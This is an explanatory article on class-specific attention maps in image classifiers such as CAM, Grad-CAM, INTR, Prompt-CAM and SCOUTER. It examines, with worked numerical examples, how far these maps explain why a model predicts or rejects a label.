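# Class-specific attention maps as explanations of why a vision model does or does not predict a label

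## What a class-specific attention map is

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a species of bird or a model of car. Most classifiers return the label and a probability, but don't show which part of the picture the decision rested on. A class-specific attention map is one way to show this. It is a grid of weights over the regions of an image, and the classifier computes a separate grid for each label, including the labels it doesn't choose. A person can then see which regions had large weights in the calculation for the chosen label and which had large weights for a rejected one.

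*Prompt-CAM* (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025) shows such maps for photographs of the Baltimore Oriole, a songbird. The two top-ranked maps for the label "Baltimore Oriole" cover the bird's orange belly and black wings. For the label "Bronzed Cowbird", which the model rejected, the two top-ranked maps on the same photographs cover the black wings and the head. The paper explains that the photographs contain some traits of a Bronzed Cowbird, its head colour and wing pattern, but lack others, such as its breast colour. In this literature, a trait is a local visible feature that sets a class apart. For example, a red patch on the wing is a trait of the Red-winged Blackbird, but the wing itself is only a body part.

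The explanation is plausible, but part of it comes from the person reading the maps, because nothing in the cowbird's maps marks the breast colour as missing. How much of the explanation the maps support depends on what the weights are and where they enter the calculation.

### From an image to logits and probabilities

An ordinary classifier works in two stages. A neural network first condenses the image into a vector of numbers, x. The classifier also holds one learned weight vector wᶜ for each label c (the superscript names the label and is not a power), and it takes the inner product of the two:

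sᶜ = wᶜ · x

The result is the label's logit, its raw score, and the label with the highest logit is the prediction. To turn logits into probabilities the classifier applies a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᶜ = exp(sᶜ) / Σⱼ exp(sʲ)

Suppose a model gives an oriole photograph logits of 4 for Baltimore Oriole, 2 for Bronzed Cowbird and 1 for Red-winged Blackbird, and that these are the only labels. The probabilities are then 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So a label's probability can fall while its logit stays the same, because another label's logit rose.

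Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis* that mainstream networks use most of their capacity for features that are the same for every label. The label-specific vectors wᶜ appear only in the last multiplication. By then the network has usually pooled the whole image into one vector, x, which no longer has a separate entry for each place in the picture.

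### Patches, attention and heads

The oriole maps come from a vision transformer, the type of network that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced. The network first cuts the image into small squares called patches. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, which makes a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's position, which the vector would not otherwise contain. It then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, in which each vector takes in information from the others.

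They do so through attention, which is a weighted average whose weights depend on the content of the image. Learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information to collect, a patch's key determines how well that patch matches the query, and its value is the information that the patch contributes. For a single query q, with the keys of all patches as the columns of a matrix K, the weights are

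α = softmax(Kᵀq/√D)

Here Kᵀq holds one number per patch, the inner product of that patch's key with the query. D is the number of components in the query, and dividing by √D keeps the inner products from growing with D. Softmax, used earlier to spread probability over labels, here spreads weight over patches. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors, Σⱼ α[j]vⱼ, where j runs over the patches. The 196 weights, arranged by patch position on the grid, form an attention map.

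Two limits of such a map follow directly from the formula. The weights always sum to one, so more weight on one patch means less on the others, and the map can never be blank. Even for a label with no support whatever in the picture, the weight has to land somewhere. And no weight is negative. A large weight means that a patch's value vector contributed a lot to the average. Whether that contribution raised or lowered a label's logit depends on the value vector, which the map leaves out. (Not every system has the first of these limits: Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *SCOUTER*, weight each region independently, so a label's whole map can be close to zero.)

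A transformer layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices and therefore its own map. The version of Prompt-CAM used in the oriole example has twelve heads, so it produces twelve maps for each label. Chowdhury and colleagues show these maps separately, in the hope that each picks out a different trait. Dallain and colleagues take the largest value across heads at each position, and Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, average them. Averaging can obscure which traits the heads picked out, since a map highlighting the belly and another highlighting the wings can merge into one patch of colour over most of the bird.

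### Why the usual attention map is the same for every label

A standard vision transformer adds one more vector to the patches, the [CLS] ("classification") token, which corresponds to no part of the image. This token gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and its final state is the vector x that the classifier multiplies by each wᶜ. When people display "the attention" of a vision transformer, they usually show the weights that the [CLS] query gives to the patches in the last layer.

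That map cannot differ between Baltimore Oriole and Bronzed Cowbird. In a simplified last layer, with one head and without the further processing that real layers contain, Chowdhury and colleagues write the logit as

sᶜ = wᶜ · Σⱼ α[j]vⱼ

The label c appears only in wᶜ. The weights α come from the single [CLS] query, which the network computes before any label is involved, so they are the same for every label. Brocki and colleagues likewise note that the map comes from the last attention layer and does not depend on the classifier that follows. Training the whole network on bird species may well shift the [CLS] attention towards regions that help tell birds apart, but the map is still class-agnostic, meaning that each head produces one map per image, whichever label a person asks about.

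Chowdhury and colleagues also use the word for a looser complaint, that [CLS] attention tends to fall on the same body parts (heads, wings, tails) in pictures of different species. That pattern was observed in trained models and could vary from one model to the next. The sameness across labels within a single image comes from the design, so training can't remove it.

The remedy is to bring the label in earlier by replacing the single [CLS] query with one learned query per label, called a class query. The formula then gives a separate set of weights αᶜ for each label on the same image. INTR, the model of Paul and colleagues, feeds the class queries to a separate decoder that reads the image features, while Prompt-CAM inserts them as extra inputs, or prompts, into a pretrained vision transformer. *CARE* (2026) still uses class-specific prompts for both the prediction and the explanation, but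 changes how the model trains.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Maps that differ by label are older than class queries. The two best-known methods obtain them from an ordinary classifier by working backwards from the logit. Both count as post-hoc explanations, meaning that somebody computes the map after the fact for a model whose prediction does not depend on it. (Other methods cover parts of the image and record how the score changes, or compare patches with learned prototypes of each class.)

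Class activation mapping, or CAM, comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters and produce a stack of grids called feature maps. Write fₖ(x, y) for the strength of feature k at position (x, y). In the networks that CAM requires, the classifier adds up each feature map over all positions and multiplies the totals by the label's weights wₖᶜ. The logit is therefore a double sum, over features and over positions, and one may do the sums in either order. Summing over features first leaves one number per position:

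Mᶜ(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ fₖ(x, y)

This grid is the class activation map, and its entries add up to the logit sᶜ, apart from a constant term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. In their example photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

The restriction is that nothing may stand between the summed feature maps and the logits except one multiplication. *Grad-CAM* (2016) removes it by using gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to a feature is the rate at which the logit would change if that feature grew slightly stronger. Grad-CAM averages this rate over all positions to get one importance weight aₖᶜ per feature map, and puts it where CAM had the classifier's own weight:

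Gᶜ(x, y) = ReLU(Σₖ aₖᶜ fₖ(x, y)), with aₖᶜ = the average over positions of ∂sᶜ/∂fₖ(x, y)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a network of the kind that CAM requires, the gradient ∂sᶜ/∂fₖ(x, y) is wₖᶜ, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM map with its negative values set to zero. In other networks the logit is a nonlinear function of the features, so the gradient describes it only near the given image, and the map's values no longer sum to any particular quantity. Vision transformers have no final convolutional layer, so implementers must choose which vectors to use instead. One implementation that Brocki and colleagues describe uses the outputs of the last attention layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audits the methodological ambiguity in this area.

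CAM and class-specific attention are different quantities, although their maps can look alike. A CAM map has positive and negative entries that sum to the label's logit, so a label with a low score has a map with a low total. A softmax attention map sums to one for every label, whether or not the model predicts it. When each heat map has its own colour scale, as in the figures of Brocki and colleagues, readers cannot see this difference.

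### Three questions in "why not this label?"

Somebody who asks why the model did not answer "Bronzed Cowbird" may want to know any of three things.

Chowdhury and colleagues address whether supporting evidence was missing when they point to the absent breast colour. A rejected label's attention map bears on this question indirectly. Paul and colleagues show maps of four candidate species for one photograph of a Rufous Hummingbird, and read each map as marking where the photograph and the candidate species look alike. If that reading is right, a cowbird map shows the support that was present, and the missing support is whatever a cowbird should have that the map does not cover. But if the map gives the breast no weight, the model may use a dark breast to recognise cowbirds and have found none, or it may never use the breast for cowbirds. Distinguishing these explanations requires the cowbird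 maps for photographs of actual cowbirds.

An orange belly might be contrary evidence, meaning that it lowers the cowbird's logit rather than just failing to raise it. If a leaf hid the bird's underside, the cowbird's dark breast would still be missing from the image, but no orange would be visible to count against the label. Li and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 7, whose horizontal stroke is evidence that the digit is not a 1. An ordinary attention map cannot mark such a region as contrary because it has no negative weights. CAM can in principle, if a feature that responds to orange has a negative weight for cowbirds. Grad-CAM discards the negative part of its map, although one variant flips the sign of the gradient to find regions whose removal would raise the label's score. Li and colleagues caution that gradients only approximate the score around the given image, so the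 highlighted regions need not be the ones that contain the contrary pattern.

*Did a rival label score higher?* If Baltimore Oriole is removed from the earlier example, with its invented logits of 4, 2 and 1, an ordinary classifier still gives the cowbird a logit of 2 and the same CAM map, but the cowbird's probability rises from 11.4% to 73.1% and it becomes the prediction. Because the map is the same whether the label wins or loses, it cannot show why the label was originally rejected. (In INTR and Prompt-CAM, the class queries can also exchange information, so the maps may change when a label is removed.) The rejection depended on the gap between two logits, and an account of that gap is a contrastive explanation, which says why the model predicted one label rather than another. A region that supports both labels equally adds nothing to the gap, even if it is bright in both maps. *Finer-CAM*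 raises this objection to earlier CAM methods, which explain each label in isolation and so also highlight regions that are predictive of similar classes.

The black wings in the oriole photographs may be a region of that kind, since they appear in the top maps of both labels, while the orange belly appears only in the oriole's. Comparing the two labels' maps therefore gives a better clue to the model's choice than the cowbird's maps alone, but it doesn't show whether the orange counted against the cowbird or only in favour of the oriole.

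## Class queries and the argument that their attention explains the score

INTR gives every label its own query and therefore its own attention map. A separate map doesn't by itself explain a label's score, because the score could still depend on something other than where the attention fell, so Paul and colleagues also changed the last step of the classifier. In a simplified version of their model, a label's logit is an average over the patches, weighted by the label's attention map. The argument that the maps are explanations depends on this formula, so it holds only to the extent that the formula matches the full model.

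### Earlier models with one query per label

Class queries predate INTR and were invented for other purposes. *Query2Label* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used them for multi-label classification, where one photograph may contain a person, a dog and a table, and the model predicts whether each is present. Averaging features over the whole picture dilutes those of a small object, so *Query2Label* gives each label its own query, which can collect features from the places where its object appears.

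The learned queries came from DETR (DEtection TRansformer), an object detector with a fixed set of learned vectors, each of which gathers information from the image to describe one possible object. DETR's queries are not tied to particular classes, and Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to predict which query will detect which kind of object. They instead assigned each query to one label.

Their queries pass through a decoder, a stack of layers that each perform three operations. In self-attention, the queries exchange information with one another. In cross-attention, each query takes a weighted average over the image, using the attention formula given earlier. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each query's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the output vector z(c) of label c by a weight vector that belongs to that label,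 adds a constant, and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

p(c) = sigmoid(wᶜ · z(c) + bᶜ)

The label therefore enters the calculation twice, once in the query and again in the output weights wᶜ.

Xu, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-class Token Transformer for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, worked on a different task, which was to outline the objects in a picture using training data that only list which objects are present. Their model, MCTformer, has no separate decoder. Its class queries are extra tokens in the vision transformer itself, one per label, and they replace the single [CLS] token. Xu and colleagues point out that these tokens have no meaning of their own, so training has to tie each one to its label. To do this, the model averages the D numbers in the output token for label c to get that label's score, and training compares the score with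 the correct answer. This average is the inner product of the output token with a vector whose entries are all 1/D. Since that vector is the same for every label, MCTformer already lacks label-specific output weights.

MCTformer's maps are processed versions of the attention weights that went into the score. The method averages attention over the last few layers, rescales each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and smooths the result using the attention between patches. A second version also multiplies the maps by CAM-style maps. *MCTformer+* (2023), a follow-up, also combines attention from several of the top layers. These steps make sense for segmentation, where a good map of a horse covers the whole horse, including any parts that didn't affect the score. But they would make the maps less useful for explaining why the model rejected a label, because after rescaling,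 even a label with no support in the picture has a map that reaches 1 somewhere.

### INTR step by step

Paul and colleagues start from a DETR model that has already learned to detect everyday objects. It consists of a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a transformer encoder that processes the resulting features further, and a decoder with six layers of eight heads each. They discard DETR's output layers and replace its object queries with one learned query per label, which makes 200 queries for CUB, a widely used set of photographs of 200 bird species. They also remove the position information that DETR adds to the keys in cross-attention, because they found that it tied queries to particular places on the grid and produced artefacts. A typical CUB photograph of about 800 by 1200 pixels gives a grid of roughly 25 by 38, so each map has about 950 weights. (INTR's regions are positions on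 this grid rather than squares cut from the photograph, but "patch" will do for both.)

With only one decoder layer and one head, the calculation has five steps:

1. The encoder turns the image into vectors x₁ to x_N, one per patch.
2. Learned matrices turn label c's query vector into q(c), and each patch vector xₙ into a key Wₖxₙ and a value Wᵥxₙ.
3. Softmax turns the match between q(c) and each key into the attention weights αₙ(c).
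4. The label's output vector is the weighted average of the values, z(c) = Σₙ αₙ(c) Wᵥxₙ.
5. The label's logit is the inner product w · z(c).

The vector w in the last step is the main difference from Query2Label. All labels share this one vector, which Paul and colleagues call the "presence" vector. It works as a yes-or-no test of whether the information a query has collected indicates that its label is present. Training adjusts the encoder, the queries, the matrices and w together, using the ordinary classification loss, which is large when the true label has a low probability.

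For the full model, the figures show attention maps from the sixth and last decoder layer. Some figures show only the few heads whose maps have the highest maximum attention weight before softmax, regardless of how much each head added to the logit.

All the queries have to pass through the decoder together, which takes a lot of computation when there are many labels. In *ComFe*, Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell (2024) use five queries per image regardless of the number of labels, so they can train on the thousand categories of ImageNet-1K. They call INTR elegant but less transparent than prototype models, because its explanations don't refer back to training images.

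### The logit as a weighted average of patch scores

Putting step 4 into step 5 gives the result on which the argument depends:

logit(c) = w · Σₙ αₙ(c) Wᵥxₙ = Σₙ sₙ αₙ(c), where sₙ = w · Wᵥxₙ

Here sₙ is the score of patch n, whereas sᶜ in the earlier formulas was a label's logit. The score sₙ depends on the image, w and Wᵥ, but not on the label. The label appears only in the attention αₙ(c), so in this simplified model any difference between two labels' logits has to come from a difference in their attention maps.

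Because the weights are never negative and sum to one, the logit is a weighted average of the patch scores. It can't exceed the highest patch score, and the only way for a label to approach that ceiling is to place its weight on high-scoring patches. An invented example with four patches and two labels, A and B, shows how this works:

| Patch | Score sₙ | A's attention | A's product | B's attention | B's product |
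|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| **Logit** | | | **1.41** | | **0.51** |

Softmax over the two logits gives A about 71% and B about 29%, so the model predicts A. Both maps have the same shape, with one bright patch at 0.7 and three dim ones at 0.1. A's logit is higher because its bright patch has a score of 2.0 and B's has a score of 0.5. Attention maps don't show patch scores, so nobody could tell from these maps alone which label the model predicted. B's logit would have been slightly higher, at 0.525, if its attention had been spread evenly over all four patches, even though the bright patch in its map looks like evidence for B.

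Paul and colleagues justify showing only the attention by arguing that the predicted label's map has to align with the patch scores, so it largely shows where the high scores are. That is true of A in the example, but the argument doesn't apply to rejected labels, whose attention may fall on patches with any score. Even a predicted label needs only a higher logit than the other labels. If A were not on the list, and the only other label besides B had the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, that label's logit would be −0.09 and the model would predict B with 65% probability, although B's map peaks on a patch with a quarter of the top score.

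*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) reports a similar objection to transformer attention maps in general, that they use only the inner products of queries and keys and discard the model's other components. In INTR's formula, the discarded part is sₙ. Displaying the products sₙαₙ(c) would restore it and also show which patches lowered a logit, as patch 4 does here.

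These products also show whether an orange belly can count against "Bronzed Cowbird". With a single head, it can't if the belly is what makes the oriole win, because the orange patches must then have high scores. Those scores apply to every label, so any attention the cowbird query gave these patches would raise the cowbird's logit. With several heads, the belly could count against the cowbird. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) shows that the matrix that combines the heads splits into one block per head, so the combined output is still a sum over patches. Applied to INTR, this means each head has its own patch scores. One head could score the orange patches positively and raise the oriole's logit when the oriole query attended to them, while another scored them negatively and lowered the cowbird's logit when the cowbird query attended to them. The two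 heads' maps might look equally bright over the belly despite these opposite effects.

### Prompt-CAM and the case for shared output weights

Prompt-CAM keeps INTR's shared vector w but drops the decoder. It builds on Visual Prompt Tuning, which adapts a pre-trained vision transformer by adding learned prompts to its inputs while the network's own weights stay frozen. Visual Prompt Tuning classifies from the [CLS] token, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues use one prompt per label and classify by taking the inner product of each prompt's output with w. Training changes only the prompts and w.

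In the Shallow version, the class prompts enter at the first layer and pass through the whole network. Chowdhury and colleagues see two drawbacks. The prompts attend to early-layer features, which are too noisy to separate similar species, and they must both adapt the network to the new images and pick out each label's traits. The Deep version, which the paper mainly uses, separates these tasks. Every layer except the last receives a set of prompts that belong to no label, and these adapt the patch features. The class prompts enter only at the last layer, so they attend only to finished patch features.

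Both papers defend the shared vector by showing what could go wrong without it. Chowdhury and colleagues consider an ordinary classifier with label-specific output weights wᶜ and a single [CLS] map, and describe what they call a "detour". Suppose the network gives every patch the same value vector v, which summarises the whole picture. Any weighted average of these vectors is v, so the logit of label c is wᶜ · v. If wᴬ · v is 1.41 and wᴮ · v is 0.51, the model predicts A with 71% probability, as in the four-patch example, whatever the attention map looks like.

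Class queries alone don't guarantee that a model's attention explains its score. Paul and colleagues built a variant, INTR-FC, that has class queries but also gives each label its own output weights. They note that it could classify correctly even if every label spread its attention evenly over the image. Query2Label also has label-specific output weights, so by the same reasoning its maps aren't guaranteed to be linked to its answers. In a side-by-side comparison for the Green Violetear, a hummingbird, INTR's maps differ more between attention heads than INTR-FC's and are more consistent across photographs. This fits the argument, but the comparison is visual and covers only one species.

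With a shared w, if all patches had the same value vector, they would all have the same score, and every label would get the same logit. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by producing patch features that differ from place to place and attention that differs from label to label. Chowdhury and colleagues present the shared w as a deliberate restriction on what the model can learn. They expect it to reduce accuracy somewhat, because an unrestricted model will find shortcuts that are useful for classification but not for analysis.

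This argument shows only that correct classification requires the true label's attention to land on higher-scoring patches than its rivals' attention does. The formula does not require those patches to contain a trait that a biologist would recognise, or even a part of the bird. The patch scores are also learned, and training can assign high values to whatever helps the correct query get the highest class score.

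### The dispute over whether attention explains a prediction

INTR's derivation addresses a debate that began with language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that read a text, give each word an attention weight, and answer from the weighted average of the word vectors. They reasoned that if attention explained the answer, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention should lead to a different answer. Neither expectation held consistently. In one negative film review, the model put a large weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights, with "was" prominent instead, that gave the same prediction of 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

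The measure of agreement was a rank correlation, which is 1 when attention and importance rank the words in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For the IMDB film reviews, the average correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37 with a recurrent encoder, in which each word's vector also takes in information from the surrounding words. It was about 0.65 with a simple encoder that processed each word on its own. On a set of newsgroup posts, the correlations were about 0.1 for the recurrent encoder and about 0.65 for the simple one. Attention was therefore a better guide to importance when each word's vector did not yet include information from other words.

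Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They disregarded everything before the attention layer and tested only whether the weights rank that layer's own inputs by importance. They first set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recorded whether the prediction changed. Removing the top item usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the prediction stayed the same. One likely reason is that several sentences in a text can each be enough to identify its topic. Because single removals were inconclusive, they also removed items in descending order of attention weight until the prediction changed, and compared the number of removals with what other rankings needed. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, ranking items by gradients instead of attention weights required fewer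 removals for more than half of the test texts. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object to how Jain and Wallace obtained their alternative weights. The search treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them. The trained network may therefore be unable to produce the alternative maps from any text, in which case it is less clear what can be inferred from them about the map it did produce.

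Paul and colleagues reply chiefly to Serrano and Smith. They argue that INTR may not suffer from the same problem, since a correct prediction in INTR requires distinct attention, and that manipulating the weights would notably change the prediction. In the four-patch example, this holds for the accepted label, A. Setting A's weight on patch 1 to zero and rescaling the other three to one third each lowers A's logit from 1.41 to 0.03, which changes the prediction to B. But doing the same to patch 2, the brightest in the map for the rejected label, B, raises B's logit from 0.51 to 0.53. The logit is a weighted average of patch scores, so removing a patch lowers it only if that patch scored above the average, and patch 2 scored just below B's.

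Jain and Wallace's test gives equally uneven results for A and B. With the patch scores fixed, A can reach a logit of 1.41 only if it puts at least 61% of its weight on patch 1. B could have reached 0.51 with the weights 0.40, 0.01, 0 and 0.59, a map that peaks on patch 4 instead of patch 2. In general, the closer a logit is to the highest patch score, the fewer maps could have produced it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to such substitute maps, since B's query did not produce this one. Still, the reply to the critics is much stronger for the label the model predicts than for the labels it rejects.

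The reply also has to account for INTR's resemblance to Jain and Wallace's film-review model, whose prediction depends on Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ), where hₜ is the vector of word t and θ is one learned output vector. This is INTR's formula with words in place of patches, so the formula alone doesn't prevent very different attention from giving the same prediction. That can happen when θ · hₜ is nearly the same for many words, which a recurrent encoder makes possible by spreading the tone of a review over all of its word vectors. The film-review model can work like this because it computes only one sum, which it can push up or down as a whole. INTR has to give different logits to many labels from one set of patch scores, so the scores can't all be alike. This competition between labels, which the film-review model lacks, is the main point of INTR's reply.

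### What the derivation leaves out

Both papers state that they simplify the model. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a single head with no residual connection, layer normalisation, MLP or other nonlinear step, and no attention between the prompts. Paul and colleagues analyse one cross-attention block, although their model has six decoder layers. Each omitted part gives the full model a way to separate labels that the formula doesn't describe.

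A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. In Prompt-CAM's Deep version, it adds the label's own prompt to the information that prompt has collected from the image. By itself, this would be harmless, because it would only give each label a fixed bonus or penalty that is the same for every image. But the MLP that follows processes the sum nonlinearly, so the same information can have different effects for different labels. This reintroduces label-specific output weights in another form.

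A toy case shows that the detour is then possible again. Both labels spread their attention evenly, so they collect the same number u, which is +1 for a photograph of an oriole and −1 for a photograph of a cowbird. The oriole prompt is +1, the cowbird prompt is −1, and x is the sum of the prompt and u. The MLP computes 2|x|, so the logit is x + 2|x|. For the oriole photograph, the logits are 6 for oriole and 0 for cowbird. For the cowbird photograph, they are 0 for oriole and 2 for cowbird. Both predictions are right, even though the two labels have identical, uniform maps on each photograph. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models use this detour. In the head-blurring procedure of Chowdhury and colleagues, flattening enough of the true label's maps changes the prediction, which suggests that trained models don't depend on the detour entirely.

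INTR's several decoder layers further weaken the link between the attention map and the score. A class query collects information from the image in each of the five layers before the sixth, and residual connections carry that information forward. The logit therefore reflects six rounds of attention, but the usual figures show only the last. *EIVE* (2026), a method for explaining individual detections by DETR-type transformers, accounts for earlier rounds by fusing cross-attention from several decoder layers into one map. The Deep version of Prompt-CAM is closer to the formula in this respect, because its class prompts pass through only one layer.

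An experiment with Prompt-CAM suggests that the layer where the class prompts enter affects how focused the maps are. Chowdhury and colleagues moved the entry point from the last layer towards the first, one layer at a time. On a photograph of a Red-winged Blackbird, the maps at first focused tightly on the red wing patch, then spread diffusely over the bird, and finally scattered over irrelevant regions, with a wrong prediction. Accuracy on the data set also fell. Every variant had the shared vector w and the same training loss, so these two are not enough to produce focused maps, although the general argument for shared weights is based on them alone.

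The queries also exchange information in every decoder layer of INTR. Paul and colleagues consider this useful because it lets the model take account of which labels are competing. From the second layer onwards, though, the queries already contain information from the image. The oriole's logit may therefore depend on information that the cowbird's query collected from a region where the oriole's own map shows little attention. In Prompt-CAM's Deep version, the class prompts interact before they have collected any information from the image, so less can pass between them.

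The most serious gap in the argument would remain even if the formula were exact. The argument treats xₙ as information about patch n, but xₙ already contains information from elsewhere in the image when the class queries attend to it. In INTR, the image has already gone through a convolutional network and a transformer encoder. In the Deep version of Prompt-CAM with a twelve-layer transformer, the patches have exchanged information in eleven layers before the class prompts are added. Suppose that patch 1 in the four-patch example is a piece of sky, and that the earlier layers have stored a summary of the whole bird there. The oriole query matches that summary and the cowbird query doesn't. All the numbers in the example stay the same and attention alone still separates the two labels, but the oriole's map peaks on the sky.

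Jeanneret and colleagues regard attention maps as partial and insufficient cues to what a model has done. They explain that the output of an attention layer is always a sum with one term per patch, but each term describes its own patch only if the layer's input vectors are local, meaning that they were computed without influence from other patches. Standard vision transformers do not meet this condition, because self-attention spreads information between patches and the MLPs then combine it nonlinearly.

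Chowdhury and colleagues partly answer this by choosing backbones such as DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, because its patch features are known to represent their own locations well. Since the backbone is frozen, training can't change its weights to store summaries in convenient patches. Training can still influence the patch features through the prompts in the earlier layers. The claim that features stay local is also based on observations of particular pre-trained networks and might not hold for another backbone.

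Jeanneret and colleagues instead enforce the condition by design in their Hindered Transformer. Its patches never attend to one another. Only the [CLS] token collects information from them, and it skips the MLPs, so a label's logit is exactly a sum of contributions from individual patches and layers. The larger version is less accurate on ImageNet than DeiT-B, a standard vision transformer of similar design (75.0% against 81.1%). Much of the loss seems to come from keeping the patches separate. With the same 600 epochs of training, the small version scores 67.8% when patches stay fully separate and 71.4% when the network averages neighbouring patches together as it goes deeper.

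## Maps of the evidence against a label

When patches exchange information before the class queries attend to them, every label's map becomes a less reliable guide to locations in the image. The maps of rejected labels have a further weakness. Paul and colleagues present INTR's attention weights as a way to understand why the model does or does not predict a class, but softmax makes every map sum to one, so the map of an absent class contains as much total attention as the map of the class that is present.

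### Why an absent label still has a bright map

Softmax depends only on differences, here how much better one patch matches the query than another. Suppose the scaled inner products of a label's query with the keys of three patches are 5, 4 and 4. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. A label that matches none of the patches might have inner products of −5, −6 and −6, which give the same weights. The overall level of the match would distinguish a label with good support from one with none, but softmax removes it from the map.

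Training affects where an absent label's attention goes. The classification loss falls when the logits of wrong labels fall, and in INTR's simplified formula a wrong label's logit falls when its attention moves to patches with low scores. The map for "Bronzed Cowbird" therefore looks the same whether a bright patch is a black wing that resembles a cowbird's, which is how Paul and colleagues would read it, or background where training has moved the label's attention because nothing there raises its score.

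Language models have a similar problem, in that their attention often collects on one early position, called an attention sink, whatever the text contains. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax can make a sink unavoidable. In the task behind the proof, each sequence begins with a start token that carries no content, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, at the trigger and zero at every other position.

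A single softmax layer can do this almost perfectly only by putting nearly all its weight on the start token whenever it has to output zero. If it put that weight on ordinary tokens instead, its value matrix would have to turn those tokens into roughly zero, and then it could not return their average at the trigger. Ran-Milo also shows that a layer with ReLU attention, which sets negative matches to zero and doesn't normalise the rest to a fixed total, solves the task exactly and puts no weight on the start token. The proof covers synthetic sequences, and a rejected label in INTR needs only a low logit, not an output of zero. INTR's queries may therefore not form sinks in this strict sense, but their weights must still add up to the fixed total that causes sinks.

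Sigmoid attention also removes the constraint. It applies 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to each inner product z separately, so each weight is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the other patches. The inner products 5, 4 and 4 become 0.993, 0.982 and 0.982, while −5, −6 and −6 become 0.007, 0.002 and 0.002, so the label with no support has a nearly blank map. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), a measure of attention sinks in models with a billion parameters fell from 45.11% with softmax to 2.46% with unnormalised sigmoid attention. Sinks did emerge when the sigmoid weights were normalised, which suggests that the fixed total matters more than the choice of function.

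A model can also use a sigmoid without applying it to the attention map. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sigmoid attention from output gating, which keeps the softmax weights and uses a sigmoid to scale the result. A gated model could shrink a rejected label's output to almost nothing while the label's map still summed to one.

### How SCOUTER computes a score

SCOUTER, a model by Li and colleagues, uses sigmoid attention. They adapted the model from slot attention, in which vectors called slots each collect information about part of a picture. SCOUTER has one slot per label, unlike the original method, whose slots belong to no class, so each SCOUTER slot is a class query.

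A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Another layer reduces each vector to 64 numbers and sets the negative ones to zero. Write fₙ for the resulting vector at region n and w(c) for the slot of label c, which starts from random values. One small network, Q, turns the slot into a query. Another, K, turns each region's vector into a key, after the model has added information about the region's position. The attention weight is

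aₙ(c) = sigmoid(Q(w(c)) · K(fₙ + position))

The model then computes the weighted sum u(c) = Σₙ aₙ(c) fₙ for each slot. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that merges new information into an existing vector, uses u(c) to update the slot. The model repeats this for three rounds, so early updates can change which regions the slot matches later. When Li and colleagues replaced the GRU with simple averaging, accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories was 79.6%, compared with 79.9% for the full model.

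An ordinary classifier would now multiply each label's vector by learned output weights. SCOUTER only adds up the 64 numbers in the final u(c). Changing the order of the sums gives

score(c) = Σₙ rₙ aₙ(c), where rₙ is the sum of the 64 numbers in fₙ

The region strength rₙ has the same role as INTR's patch score sₙ, but it cannot be negative, because the model has already removed the negative numbers from fₙ.

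The formula also describes SCOUTER more fully than the corresponding formula describes INTR, because SCOUTER's score comes directly from the final weighted sum and the earlier rounds affect it only by changing the last map. Two earlier cautions still apply. A convolutional network mixes neighbouring regions, so fₙ does not describe region n alone, and the published maps show aₙ(c) without rₙ, so a bright region may have contributed little.

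### The area penalty

Li and colleagues found that the model sometimes attended to a broad area covering several pieces of evidence at once. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × (sum of all attention weights, over every region and every label)

A larger λ penalizes attention more heavily, so the model relies on fewer and smaller regions. On the 100 ImageNet categories, raising λ from 1 to 10 cut the average area of the true label's map from 0.156 to 0.048, and accuracy showed no clear trend. Li and colleagues define area as the sum of a map's weights over all pixels, but these figures are evidently averages per pixel, so 0.048 corresponds to full attention on 4.8% of the image.

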